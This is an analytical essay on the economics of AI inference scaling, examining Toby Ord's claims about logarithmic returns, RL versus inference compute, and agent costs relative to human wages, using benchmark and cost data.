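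Wrong answers can also do harm. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) considers programming tasks where the tests sometimes pass faulty code. If accepting a wrong solution does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts is zero for almost all the models it covers. Software tests are among the better checks available, yet Brown and colleagues report that 11.3 per cent of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code.

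Longer reasoning doesn't remove the difficulty. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) links extended reasoning to models abandoning correct answers. McFadyen and colleagues saw this on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On Humanity's Last Exam, they compared models that were told whether each submission was right with models that were not. Further submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Even 9.3 is a generous estimate, because it counts a question as solved if any submission was right.

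So the second premise holds best for work that is easy to check, such as code with good tests. For other work, the returns can be much worse than logarithmic.

### Moving, steepening or raising the curve

In the Forethought essay, Ord distinguishes three ways a better model can change the curve. The curve can move to the left, so that every score becomes cheaper by the same factor. It can become steeper, so that each further gain multiplies the cost by a smaller factor. Or it can level off at a higher score.

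The first two are easy to compare with his rule of thumb.

| | Cost of 20% | Cost of 50% | Cost of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original curve | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Moved left by a factor of ten | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Twice as steep | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |

Ord considers shifting the curve to the left the least valuable improvement, because an exponentially growing cost still grows exponentially after it is divided by a constant. He gives alpha-beta pruning as an example of making the curve steeper. It lets a chess program skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice, which halves the exponent in the cost of looking ahead. He also values a higher ceiling. If an old model levels off at 40 per cent and a new one at 80, the new one can do things the old one could not do at any budget.

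His ranking makes sense for problems that can keep getting larger, as in computer science, but it is less convincing for a benchmark that stops at 100 per cent. In the table, the tenfold move to the left, which a user would see as a 90 per cent price cut, is as good as doubling the slope at a score of 80 per cent and better at every lower score.

Models differ in all three ways. Brown and colleagues found that curves for models from the same family had similar slopes but different horizontal positions, so a stronger model needed fewer attempts by a roughly constant factor. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models started to succeed at lower budgets, reached higher scores and, except on HealthBench, climbed faster once they had started. The most consistent change was in which tasks the models could solve at all, with newer models solving more on all six benchmarks in that analysis.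 On four of the benchmarks, newer models also used clearly fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve, but there was no clear saving in tokens on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, two of the hardest.

This improves capability, but its effect on cost is mixed. Each new generation makes larger budgets worthwhile, which gives users a reason to spend more. To tell which change has occurred, one has to test both models at overlapping budgets, and OpenAI's ARC-AGI result for o3 did not allow that comparison with o1.

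### What a percentage point is worth

Percentage scores are a fairly arbitrary scale, but the formula treats a ten-point gain as the same anywhere on it. Without its two hardest groups, the five-group benchmark above would show a gain of 33 points for each tenfold increase instead of 20, even though the model hadn't changed. Measuring progress in another unit, such as the length of task a model can complete, might give a curve of a different shape.

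I think the objection is right about the slope but leaves the cost where it was.

If a model needs 100 times the computation to get from one level of performance to another, that factor is the same whatever scale is used to measure performance. The scale affects only whether the steps in between look equal.

Odds may describe these gains better than percentages. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 71 long research and engineering tasks. In eight of ten task categories, an S-shaped curve fitted the scores better than a straight line when computation was plotted on a logarithmic axis. On that curve, each doubling of computation multiplies the odds, meaning the score divided by its shortfall from 100 per cent, by a fixed factor. Ord's climb from 20 to 80 per cent takes the odds from 1/4 to 4, so each doubling would multiply them by about 1.5.

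This matters most at high scores, where the last points may be the most valuable. Suppose a job has ten steps that must all go right, and nobody catches errors along the way. The table extends Ord's rule along the S-shaped curve, again with the cost of a 20 per cent score as one unit.

| Success on each step | Relative cost | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 11% |
| 90% | 385 | 35% |
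| 95% | 1,330 | 60% |
| 99% | 20,600 | 90% |

Raising the score from 80 to 90 per cent nearly quadruples the cost, but it also more than triples the number of finished jobs, so the cost per finished job rises by less than a fifth. Returns in useful work are therefore almost constant over that range, despite the diminishing returns in the score. Between 95 and 99 per cent, however, the cost per finished job rises about tenfold.

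Some work, such as a proof, is worth nothing until it is complete. If each attempt costs $1 and has a 1 per cent chance of success, and a program can check the result, a proof costs $100 on average. The logarithmic benchmark curve doesn't matter to a buyer who values that proof at $10,000. It matters again when the same buyer moves on to harder problems, because the average cost rises to $1,000 when the chance per attempt is 0.1 per cent, and to $10,000 when it is 0.01 per cent.

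A smooth average can also hide uneven returns. In the results of Zheng and colleagues, average scores rose from 38.3 to 44.9 between the early and late parts of the runs, while the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83 to 48 per cent. Late in a run, extra computation often brought no gain.

### What the logarithm implies about cost

Logarithmic returns determine how fast costs multiply, but a very low starting cost can still be low after several multiplications. In tests by Brown and colleagues, each of DeepSeek's attempts at a software fault cost 0.72 cents, so 250 attempts cost about $1.80. With five attempts per fault, DeepSeek solved 29.6 per cent of the problems for $10.80 in total, while GPT-4o solved 24 per cent with one attempt each for $39.

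The formula describes one model on one benchmark, so it also doesn't imply that costs must grow exponentially over time. Users spend more only while the next gain seems worth the cost. Their spending would keep multiplying year after year only if they kept seeking further gains of the same size and had no cheaper way to get them.

Under Ord's rule, a tenfold fall in the price of computation adds 30 points to the score at the same budget, provided the model hasn't reached its ceiling. If the price fell by a constant percentage each year, the score at a fixed budget would rise by a constant number of points each year.

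## How much recent progress depends on longer computation

Ord's third premise is that much of AI progress comes from longer computation. Logarithmic returns to inference limit progress only to the extent that this is true. In October 2025 he published two estimates to support the premise. One was of how much of the gain from the first reasoning models came from longer output, and the other was of how much RL training it would take to match a given increase in inference.

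### Splitting the gain from a reasoning model

A reasoning model differs in two ways from its base model, the model before RL training. RL has changed its weights, so it may do better at any given output length, and its outputs are much longer. To separate the two effects, Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, commonly called Sonnet 3.6. He assumed that Sonnet 3.6 was the base model.

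Using test results from Epoch AI, he proceeded as follows:

1. Plot Sonnet 3.7's scores at several reasoning budgets against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic axis. The points lie close to a straight line.
2. Add the base model's score to the same chart. It falls slightly below the line.
3. Measure the gap between the base model and the line at the base model's own output length. Ord calls this the RL boost, because it takes no extra tokens.
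4. Attribute the remaining climb along the line to longer output.

On MATH level 5, a set of hard problems from school competitions, reinforcement learning raised the score by 6 points. Sonnet 3.7 gained another 28 points by using outputs up to 30 times as long. Inference scaling therefore accounted for 82 per cent of the 34-point gain.

| Benchmark | Points from RL at equal length | Points from longer output | Share from longer output |
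|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The 92 per cent figure is probably too high, since the base model scored near zero on that benchmark and the trend can't be a straight line at such low scores. Ord says the RL boost is still substantially smaller than the gain from longer output with any S-shaped curve he fits instead.

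His assumption about the base model is plausible but unconfirmed. If Anthropic had also improved the base model in other ways, the measured RL boost would include those improvements, and RL's real contribution at equal length would be even smaller, which would strengthen his conclusion.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg had already compared the same two models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* and found a roughly even split. They expressed each gain as the increase in pre-training that would have produced it, and credited RL training with everything Sonnet 3.7 gained with its extended thinking off. But even in that mode, Sonnet 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Ord's method counts the benefit of that extra text as inference scaling. This seems better for a question about costs, because customers pay for the text whether or not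 it is labelled as reasoning.

Ord's percentages depend on how much inference the user buys. On MATH level 5, the line rises about 19 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. A user who allowed only three times the base model's output would gain 9 points from longer output and 6 from RL, so longer output would account for 60 per cent of the gain instead of 82.

The two contributions also depend on each other. RL taught the model to use outputs 30 times as long, so the user would lose all 34 points without RL and 28 without the longer outputs. Ord's split is therefore a poor measure of how important RL was, but it does measure how much of the improvement the user has to pay for on every request, which is what his argument is about.

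This evidence, though, covers only one pair of models from early 2025 and three benchmarks in mathematics and science. Ho and Berg looked at a wider set and found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks. They also warn that benchmarks tend to use questions with easily checked answers, on which reasoning models do best.

### How much RL it takes to replace inference

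A developer might hope to escape the recurring cost by doing more RL training, so that the model needs fewer tokens to reach a given score. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates that this is a bad trade. On the o1 chart, the line for RL training is half as steep as the line for inference, so the same gain takes twice as many factors of ten:

increase in RL compute = (increase in inference compute)²

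It takes 10 times as much RL to match about 3 times as much inference, and 10,000 times as much RL to match 100 times as much inference.

Ord checked his rule against later models. In its launch video for o3, the successor to o1, OpenAI showed scores on a version of AIME over four tenfold increases in RL compute, three for o1 and one more for o3. The score rose from about 26 to 88 per cent, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase, compared with the 15 that Ord's rule predicts. If o3 had ten times as much RL training as o1, o1 should need about three times as many tokens to match it, and OpenAI's charts show roughly that.

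On SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. This check is weaker because Ord has no separate figure for GPT-5's RL training. He says only that the result would fit another tenfold increase in RL training, and GPT-5 may have improved for other reasons.

RL scales badly partly because the model may generate thousands of tokens and receive feedback only on whether the result was right, while pre-training provides feedback on every token. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as pre-training does.

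This did little harm while RL was a tiny part of training compute. In the table below, pre-training uses one unit of compute and RL compute grows tenfold at each step.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8× |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5× |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2× |

Under Ord's rule, each step is worth as much as tripling the number of tokens. At the first step, a one-time 9 per cent increase in training cost saves the developer from tripling the cost of every answer. At the third, the same benefit requires multiplying the total training budget by 5.5. Ord thought xAI had reached the start of the third step by July 2025, because its launch video for Grok 4 showed RL compute about level with pre-training. He believed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind, and that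 after one more tenfold increase, RL scaling would no longer be cheap.

Ord also estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to produce a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That gain took about 100 times more pre-training, which Ord equates with 1,000 times more inference, and he squares the 1,000 to get the figure for RL. His estimate is probably too high. Jones's measurements for Hex, one of Ord's two sources for the 1,000, imply about 225 instead, which squares to about 50,000. But Grok 4 already used 200,000 chips, so even a 50,000-fold increase is far out of reach.

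A developer with a growing number of queries can still justify more RL, even though RL is no longer cheap. At Ord's exchange rate, a hundredfold increase in RL replaces a tenfold increase in inference. At that rate, Erdil's formula implies that a developer should spend half as much on RL as on inference. If the number of queries then grows a hundredfold, the cheapest way to keep performance constant, leaving pre-training aside, is to use about 22 times as much RL and about a fifth as much inference on each query.

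In October, Ord described inference as the only kind of scaling left. He later gave a milder forecast in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He still considered the gains from RL unsustainable, but expected some developers to return to pre-training and the industry to settle on a mixture of pre-training, RL and inference scaling.

### Denain's doubts about the estimate

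Denain partly agrees in his Epoch AI reply. When a model can already solve a task given enough inference, he thinks more inference is often more efficient than more RL. He even thinks Ord may underrate inference, because the estimates mostly leave out techniques such as repeated attempts.

Ord is less confident in the figure of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, his slopes are based on a few data points, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders don't have.

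Denain's more important objection is that a better algorithm can change the slope. He cites a study in which a method called Scaled RL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, another RL method, on comparable benchmarks. The study used much less compute than OpenAI used for o1 and o3, so the result may not hold at that scale. But Ord's estimate is very sensitive to the slope, because the slope determines the exponent. If RL's slope doubled while the slope for inference stayed the same, 100 times more RL would match 100 times more inference. If RL's slope were one and a half times as steep, the required increase in RL would fall from 10,000 times to about 460 times.

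Denain thinks some improvement of this kind has probably happened. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a small part of the cost of training, and developers have since built better and more varied tasks to train on. However, Denain has no measurements showing a steeper slope in frontier models, and Ord has none showing that the old slope persisted after o3. The 10,000 figure is based on how one company's early method performed on competition mathematics, so it is weak evidence about how much compute RL needs now.

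Neither of them thinks better RL would remove the need for long outputs. Denain points out that RL has enabled models to do tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of inference, including many of the tasks METR uses. He agrees with Ord that RL does this largely by making longer outputs productive, whether they are reasoning, calls to other software or finished text. To fix a bug in a large program, for example, a model has to read files, change the code, run the tests and try again. RL doesn't seem to fit more of these steps into each pass through the weights, so users have to pay for a long output each time they want such work done. Greenblatt's point that a person would also need longer for these tasks affects whether that cost is high, but not whether it recurs.

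Models are getting better at answering without written reasoning. In *Think Fast*, Gould, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested this on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. They estimated each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Without written reasoning, the horizon of the best models has doubled roughly every year for six years, reaching just over three minutes with GPT-5.5. Their median forecast is over 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

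GPT-5.5's horizon is a little over 1,500 reasoning tokens. That many tokens would cost about six cents at GPT-6.2 Astra's price, so the saving is useful for short questions but small compared with the cost of long tasks. Denain, who had noted the same trend earlier, doubts that RL is causing it and suspects that it may require larger models, which would make each token more expensive.

### Low and high effort in 2026

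Comparing effort settings shows how much current models still gain from longer computation. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs them at different settings on an index that combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The table compares the lowest and highest reasoning settings of four models released between July and September 2026. The figures for the first three come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* and *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*. Those for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has since replaced with GPT-6.2 Astra, come from the model's own Artificial Analysis page.

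| Model | Score | Output tokens for the whole index | Cost per task | Points per tenfold increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 to 51 | 26 to 140 million | $1.10 to $5.86 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 to 47 | 13 to 90 million | $0.26 to $1.99 | 17 |
| Grok 4.6 | 35 to 44 | 21 to 97 million | $0.48 to $2.32 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43 to 57 | 10 to 54 million | $1.42 to $6.24 | 19 |

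Astra's scores come from version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, which uses a different set of tests, so they can't be compared with the other scores in the table.

Longer computation still clearly improves all four models' scores, at fairly similar rates. These rates are well below Ord's 30 points per tenfold increase in computation, although an index that averages many tests may not behave like a single benchmark.

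Most of the improvement comes at the lower effort settings. Opus 5 gains 6 of its 12 points from low to medium, which doubles the cost, while the last step up adds one point for about a dollar more per task. Grok 4.6 gains 8 of its 9 points by medium. The testing company Vals.ai found that Opus 5 scored 76.7 per cent at low effort on Vibe Code Bench, a programming test, 89.8 at high and 88.4 at the maximum, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

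If a model scored 42 at low effort and 46 at high effort, users could get most of its performance at the lower price. The cost of reasoning would then hardly limit access to that performance, at least on the tasks in the index.

A model at low effort may already reason at some length, so comparing effort settings can miss part of what it gains from longer computation. At their lowest settings, Grok 4.6 writes about 10,000 tokens per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 4,000. Ord's comparison starts from a base model that hadn't learned to reason at length, so much of the gain he measured could come from reasoning that newer models do even at their lowest setting. Artificial Analysis also tested GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning turned off, and it scored 28. The full gain from reasoning is 19 points, and the low setting provides 5 of them. Even with reasoning off, the model may work through a problem in its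 visible answer, as Sonnet 3.7 did, so the 28 may include some gain from longer computation.

A small gap can also have more ordinary explanations. Two settings may use similar amounts of computation, as with Grok 4.6's top two, which differ by 3 per cent in tokens and have the same score. Or an average may hide tasks that need a lot of reasoning. Between low and maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol gains 15 points on the engineering version of the index but only 8 on the legal one.

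Above all, effort settings compare a model with itself, while Ord's premise is about progress from one model to the next. In a September test by Artificial Analysis (2026) on the older version of the index, GPT-6 Astra scored 53 at maximum effort, 6 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra wrote 27,000 tokens per task, slightly fewer than Sol's 29,000, so by Ord's method none of the gain came from longer output. Claude Fable 5.1 also scored 53 but used 78,000 tokens per task, so even among the best models, equal performance can take very different amounts of text. The third premise fits the arrival of reasoning models much better than the step from Sol to Astra.

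At its best setting, Astra still cost more to use than Sol, averaging $3.26 per task against $1.99, because OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token. If Astra is a larger model, the gain came from training, but the larger size still raised the cost of every use. OpenAI hasn't disclosed Astra's size, and the higher price could also reflect a larger profit margin.

Anthropic's models had moved in the opposite direction that summer. On a test of long office projects, Opus 5 at maximum effort averaged 103 turns per task, compared with 55 for Opus 4.8 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A turn is one round in which the model writes something or uses a tool and then gets the result.

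Astra's brevity may have hurt its performance. On GDPval-AA, which tests work from 44 occupations, Astra took 24 turns per task where Sol took 45, and its rating was about 45 points lower. Artificial Analysis doesn't establish that taking fewer turns caused the lower rating, but a lower rating is what one would expect if some work can't be done in fewer steps.

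## Whether AI work is getting dearer relative to human work

Ord's fourth premise compares the cost of AI with human wages because, for most work, the alternative to paying for AI is paying a person. This comparison does not apply to tasks that no person can do. The human-cost ratio is the cost of having AI do a task divided by the cost of having a person do it. If an agent uses $6 of computation on a job that would take a $120-an-hour engineer one hour, the ratio is 5 per cent. A higher AI cost per task makes AI less competitive only if this ratio rises.

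### Ord's hourly cost

In his December 2025 piece on AI agents, Ord turned the cost of a task into an hourly rate:

hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon ÷ length of that horizon

The hourly cost is based on how long a task would take a human, not how long the model runs. Claude Opus 4.1 had a time horizon of two hours. If an attempt at a two-hour task cost $10, the hourly cost would be $5, even if the model finished in ten minutes. Dividing the hourly cost by an engineer's hourly wage gives the ratio of the model's cost to a human's, ignoring failed attempts.

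Ord notes that over seven years, models grew about 4,000-fold in size and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task, while researchers found large efficiencies that offset part of the cost. Time horizons grew from seconds to hours over the same period. If horizons and costs both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster, the best agents become less competitive with people even as their horizons lengthen, and METR's trend starts to resemble what Ord calls "the Formula 1 of AI performance", a display of what is possible regardless of price.

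Ord asked METR for its cost data, but METR's total spending on each model doesn't show whether AI work is getting more expensive relative to human work. METR wants to know the best a model can do, so it lets the model run until its performance stops improving, and sometimes for much longer. Ord instead used a chart, published with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, that plots time horizon against cost for several models and for human engineers.

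### The cheapest point and the point of saturation

Both axes of the chart are logarithmic. The human line is nearly straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. The model curves climb and then flatten.

On such a chart, points with the same hourly cost lie on a diagonal line, and lines further to the left mean lower hourly costs. For each model, Ord drew the leftmost diagonal that touches its curve. He calls the point of contact the sweet spot, because the model's hourly cost is lowest there. Beyond it, lengthening the horizon by 1 per cent raises the cost by more than 1 per cent. He also marked a saturation point, where the same increase raises the cost by 10 per cent, though he admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

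He put the human engineer at $120 an hour at best, and reported these figures for the models:

| Model | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | $0.40, at its sweet spot | – |
| Grok 4 | $0.40, at its sweet spot | $13, where its final plateau starts |
| GPT-5 | $13, on 45-minute tasks | $120, on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40, at its sweet spot | $350, on 1.5-hour tasks |

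Cost can rise quickly near a model's limit. With GPT-5, a 45-minute task would cost about $10 and a two-hour task $240, which is 24 times as much for work 2.7 times as long. The additional 75 minutes would cost about $184 an hour, well above the engineer's rate.

Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. He took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that some are already close to human costs. He concluded that METR's trend partly reflects unsustainable spending, and that practical use of agents will fall further behind the trend over time. The length of that delay also depends on how fast prices fall after release, which Epoch AI puts at a factor of five to ten a year.

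Ord acknowledges that the chart covers few models and that he didn't plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a trend line. He also notes that some curves jump at the end because a model submitted its answer only when its budget had almost run out. He was puzzled that OpenAI's models looked so much more expensive than the rest. METR had estimated their costs from those of o1, an older model, and Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower. If they were five times lower, o3 would cost $70 an hour at its limit and GPT-5 $24, both below the engineer's rate. This correction would also weaken the pattern he found, because OpenAI's models are at its expensive end.

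Correct prices wouldn't fix another problem with the chart. METR explains, for a later chart of the same kind, that it gives each model one fixed budget and counts every run still unfinished at a given level of spending as a failure. The horizontal axis is therefore a cap on what a model is allowed to spend on any task, and a typical task at the model's horizon may cost much less.

Suppose a model finishes two-hour tasks for $5 and some eight-hour tasks for $40. Raising the spending cap from $5 to $40 adds successes on the eight-hour tasks, which might lift the model's fitted 50% horizon from one and a half hours to two. Ord's method would then give an hourly cost of $20 ($40 divided by two hours), even though the model does the two-hour tasks for $2.50 an hour and the eight-hour ones for $5 an hour. The size of this error can differ between models, so both the level of hourly costs and their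 trend are uncertain.

The later chart, from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, uses tokens instead of dollars. Ord thinks it confirms the link between longer horizons and higher cost, and suggests that the OpenAI prices in the first chart were too high. METR warns that comparing token counts between models can mislead because the models ran on different software, so the chart is better evidence about a single model than about differences between models. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond five million, so a buyer could have saved most of the maximum budget with little loss in performance.

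### Larger tasks or more spending on the same task

In his piece for Redwood Research, Greenblatt objects to counting every increase in spending per task as "inference scaling". He uses the term only when spending rises relative to what a person would cost, which excludes increases that come only from larger tasks.

| Task | Human cost | AI cost | Human-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour of engineering | $120 | $6 | 5% |
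| Four hours of engineering | $480 | $24 | 5% |
| Four hours of engineering, with far more computation | $480 | $240 | 50% |

Going from $6 to $24 quadruples the bill but leaves AI as competitive as before. A company could quadruple the bill again for a 16-hour task and still pay 5 per cent of what the engineer would charge. Going from $24 to $240 also buys a better result, but another tenfold increase would cost far more than the engineer would charge.

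Greenblatt expects each model's cost to grow in proportion to task length at first, as a person's does, until the model approaches its limit and extra computation helps less. A more capable model stays in the proportional range for longer. For some work that is easy to check, he suggests that once a model has left that range, doubling the length of task it can complete might take eight times as much computation. Because the human cost only doubles, the ratio of AI cost to human cost would then quadruple each time task length doubled. If the ratio were 5 per cent on a four-hour task, it would be 20 per cent at eight hours, 80 per cent at 16 and 320 per cent at 32.

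Ord and Greenblatt agree on more than their titles suggest. Ord's hourly cost already allows for larger tasks, and he says that the ratio of AI cost to human cost would stay the same if costs and horizons grew at the same rate. But they disagree about what happened. Greenblatt suspects that progress in 2025 came mostly from models completing longer tasks at a similar ratio, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His curves are not evidence for this view, because he drew them from what he calls "fake data" to illustrate the distinction.

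One could decide between them by measuring the cost of running successive models on tasks near their own 50% horizons and dividing it by the human cost of those tasks. A rising ratio would support Ord. A reader of Greenblatt's post proposed a quicker test, which is to compare the doubling times of horizons and costs. If horizons double every four months and costs every three, then over a year horizons grow eightfold and costs sixteenfold, so the ratio doubles. At that rate, a ratio of 5 per cent would reach 100 per cent in a little over four years.

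One could also cap spending at, say, 5 per cent of the human cost and see how fast the horizon grows. If it grows as fast as it does without the cap, higher relative spending isn't driving progress.

### What METR knows about cost

In AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode recorded in September 2025, METR's David Rein roughly compared the costs of AI and human work. METR was then limiting models to about eight million tokens per task. Rein said that on the longer tasks this was at least ten times cheaper than paying a person with the relevant expertise, though he didn't have exact numbers, partly because discounts for cached text complicate the calculation. At least ten times cheaper than Ord's engineer means $12 an hour or less, far below the $120 and $350 that Ord read off the chart for GPT-5 and o3. Given the doubts about the chart, Rein's figure is probably the better guide to the level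 of costs in 2025. It doesn't show whether costs are rising or falling, and he expected very long tasks to become expensive as models learn to use more computation.

The human cost in the ratio is uncertain too. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the task lengths are based on skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they came to each task with little context, like a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the project may need much less time. If that employee does a nominal one-hour task in 30 minutes, a $6 attempt costs 10 per cent of the human price instead of 5. METR's tasks are also mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the agents it tests do substantially worse when people judge the result as a whole. METR publishes its raw data, so others can calculate ratios for these tasks,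 but the figures won't easily apply to messier work.

METR (July 2026) proposed comparing AI and human spending by the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. On smaller budgets the agent achieves more than the person, and on larger budgets it achieves less. The measure assumes that returns diminish faster for agents than for people, which METR thinks describes current agents well.

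METR tested its expenditure horizon metric on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two prolific contributors estimated that each 1 per cent improvement took around 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then ran six long attempts with AI agents, starting from a record set in March 2026. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real speedups of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports.

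These results partly support both sides. The newer models were worth using over a range of budgets where the older ones were worth nothing, as Greenblatt would expect. But if a run used a full $10,000, Opus 4.8's improvement cost about $6,700 per percentage point, or 2.7 times the human price. A sensible buyer would have switched to people well before spending that much. Running the agent again wouldn't necessarily help, because it may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement, and the first run may already have found most of them.

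The experiment is weak evidence about inference costs because, in most runs, 70 to 90 per cent of the money went on computers for the agents' experiments, not on the models' tokens. The human figure rests on very uncertain estimates of people's time, and METR tested agents working alone, though researchers usually work with agents. The Decoder adds that the tests left out several newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

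### Counting failures

An hourly cost at the 50% horizon covers the attempt, and half the attempts fail. If a buyer retries until the work is right,

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Ord's figure of $350 an hour for o3 doubles to $700 per successful hour of work if half of its attempts fail, as they do at its 1.5-hour horizon. A successful task of that length therefore costs $1,050, compared with $180 for the engineer. The same correction raises the cost of a model at 5 per cent of the engineer's wage to only 10 per cent of that wage.

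Longer tasks cost more per success because each attempt takes more work and fewer attempts succeed. If success falls from 50 to 25 per cent when a task doubles in length, each attempt costs twice as much and the buyer needs twice as many on average, so the cost per success quadruples. The human wage for the task only doubles, so the cost of AI work relative to human work doubles. This calculation assumes that the cost of an attempt is proportional to the time a human would need for the task, that attempts fail independently, and that the buyer can recognise a failure at no cost.

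A fall from 50 to 25 per cent is what one gets if an agent runs a constant risk of failing in each minute of human work. Ord had proposed this pattern in 2025. With H for the 50% horizon and L for the length of the task,

success rate = 0.5^(L/H)

Ord withdrew the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and now thinks the risk probably declines over the course of a task. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), the analysis that led to this change raises L/H to a power κ (kappa), which is between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. The table compares a constant risk with κ = 0.6 for an agent whose attempts cost 5 per cent of the wage.

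| Task length, in horizons | Success, constant risk | Cost per success, relative to wage | Success, declining risk | Cost per success, relative to wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 71% | 7% | 63% | 8% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 20% | 35% | 14% |
| 4 | 6% | 80% | 20% | 25% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1,280% | 9% | 56% |

The agent becomes more expensive than a person on tasks a little over four times its horizon if the risk is constant, and about eleven times if the risk declines. For tasks no longer than the horizon, the choice of formula hardly matters. For longer tasks, a longer horizon saves the buyer more than a lower price does. If the risk is constant and a task is eight times as long as the horizon, doubling the horizon cuts the task's cost by a factor of 16, as much as a 94 per cent price cut would.

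### When another attempt doesn't help

Both columns of costs rest on the assumption that failures are independent, but real failures often are not. METR found that a GPT-5 agent, given tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, succeeded every time on about a third of them and had mixed results on another third. It failed every time on the rest, so money spent retrying those tasks is wasted.

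Suppose the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed third. The first round of attempts solves half of all tasks, so each success takes two attempts. The second round solves only one in six of the remaining tasks, because the agent cannot solve most of them, so each further success takes six attempts. That rises to ten in the third round, 18 in the fourth and 34 in the fifth. Four rounds are worthwhile if each attempt costs 5 per cent of the wage, but only one is if each attempt costs 20 per cent.

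Giving up usually means passing the task to a person. If r is the human-cost ratio of one attempt and p its chance of success, trying the agent once and then paying a person for the failures costs

r + (1 − p)

as a share of the wage bill. The agent saves money whenever r is below p. At 5 per cent and even odds, the total is 55 per cent of the wage bill, and four rounds with GPT-5's pattern of failures would lower it to 47. The supposedly cheap agent therefore saves about half the wage bill, because people still do the tasks that it can't.

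Differences between tasks can also make the risk of failure seem to decline when it doesn't. If easy and hard tasks are mixed, the long tasks that an agent completes tend to be the ones that suit it. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that repeated runs of the same task can separate this effect from a real decline within each task, which a single curve across many tasks can't do.

Tests from autumn 2026 suggest that differences between tasks matter a good deal. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), agents made three attempts at each of 70 tasks using scanned financial records, and usually solved a task in all three or in none. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) lengthened tasks of the same type step by step. A constant risk of failure fit the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff, and strong models stayed almost perfect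 up to a critical length. The formula for cost per success does not help a buyer whose tasks are past such a cliff.

Checking costs money as well. If an engineer spends 15 minutes reviewing each attempt at a one-hour task, the cost of an attempt rises from $6 to $36. At a 50 per cent success rate, the cost per success rises from $12 to $72, or 60 per cent of the engineer's hourly wage. Review accounts for $60 of that, so cheaper tokens would do little to reduce it. An unnoticed failure can be worse. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) counts harmful side effects, such as an office agent emailing the wrong person. Claude Fable 5, the best model there, completed 97.7 per cent of 690 office tasks, but someone may still need to check them all to find the roughly one in forty that failed.

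### Recent tests that report cost

Several 2026 benchmarks report what agents cost on professional work. The last column below converts the cost per success into human working time at Ord's rate of $120 an hour. The agent is cheaper if a person would need longer than that to do the task, ignoring the cost of review and the tasks the agent never solves.

| Test | Work | Cost per success | Equivalent human time |
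|---|---|---|---|
| Buildrix | Building engineering | $0.73 | 22 seconds |
| HealthAgentBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Healthcare tasks | $3.58 | 1.8 minutes |
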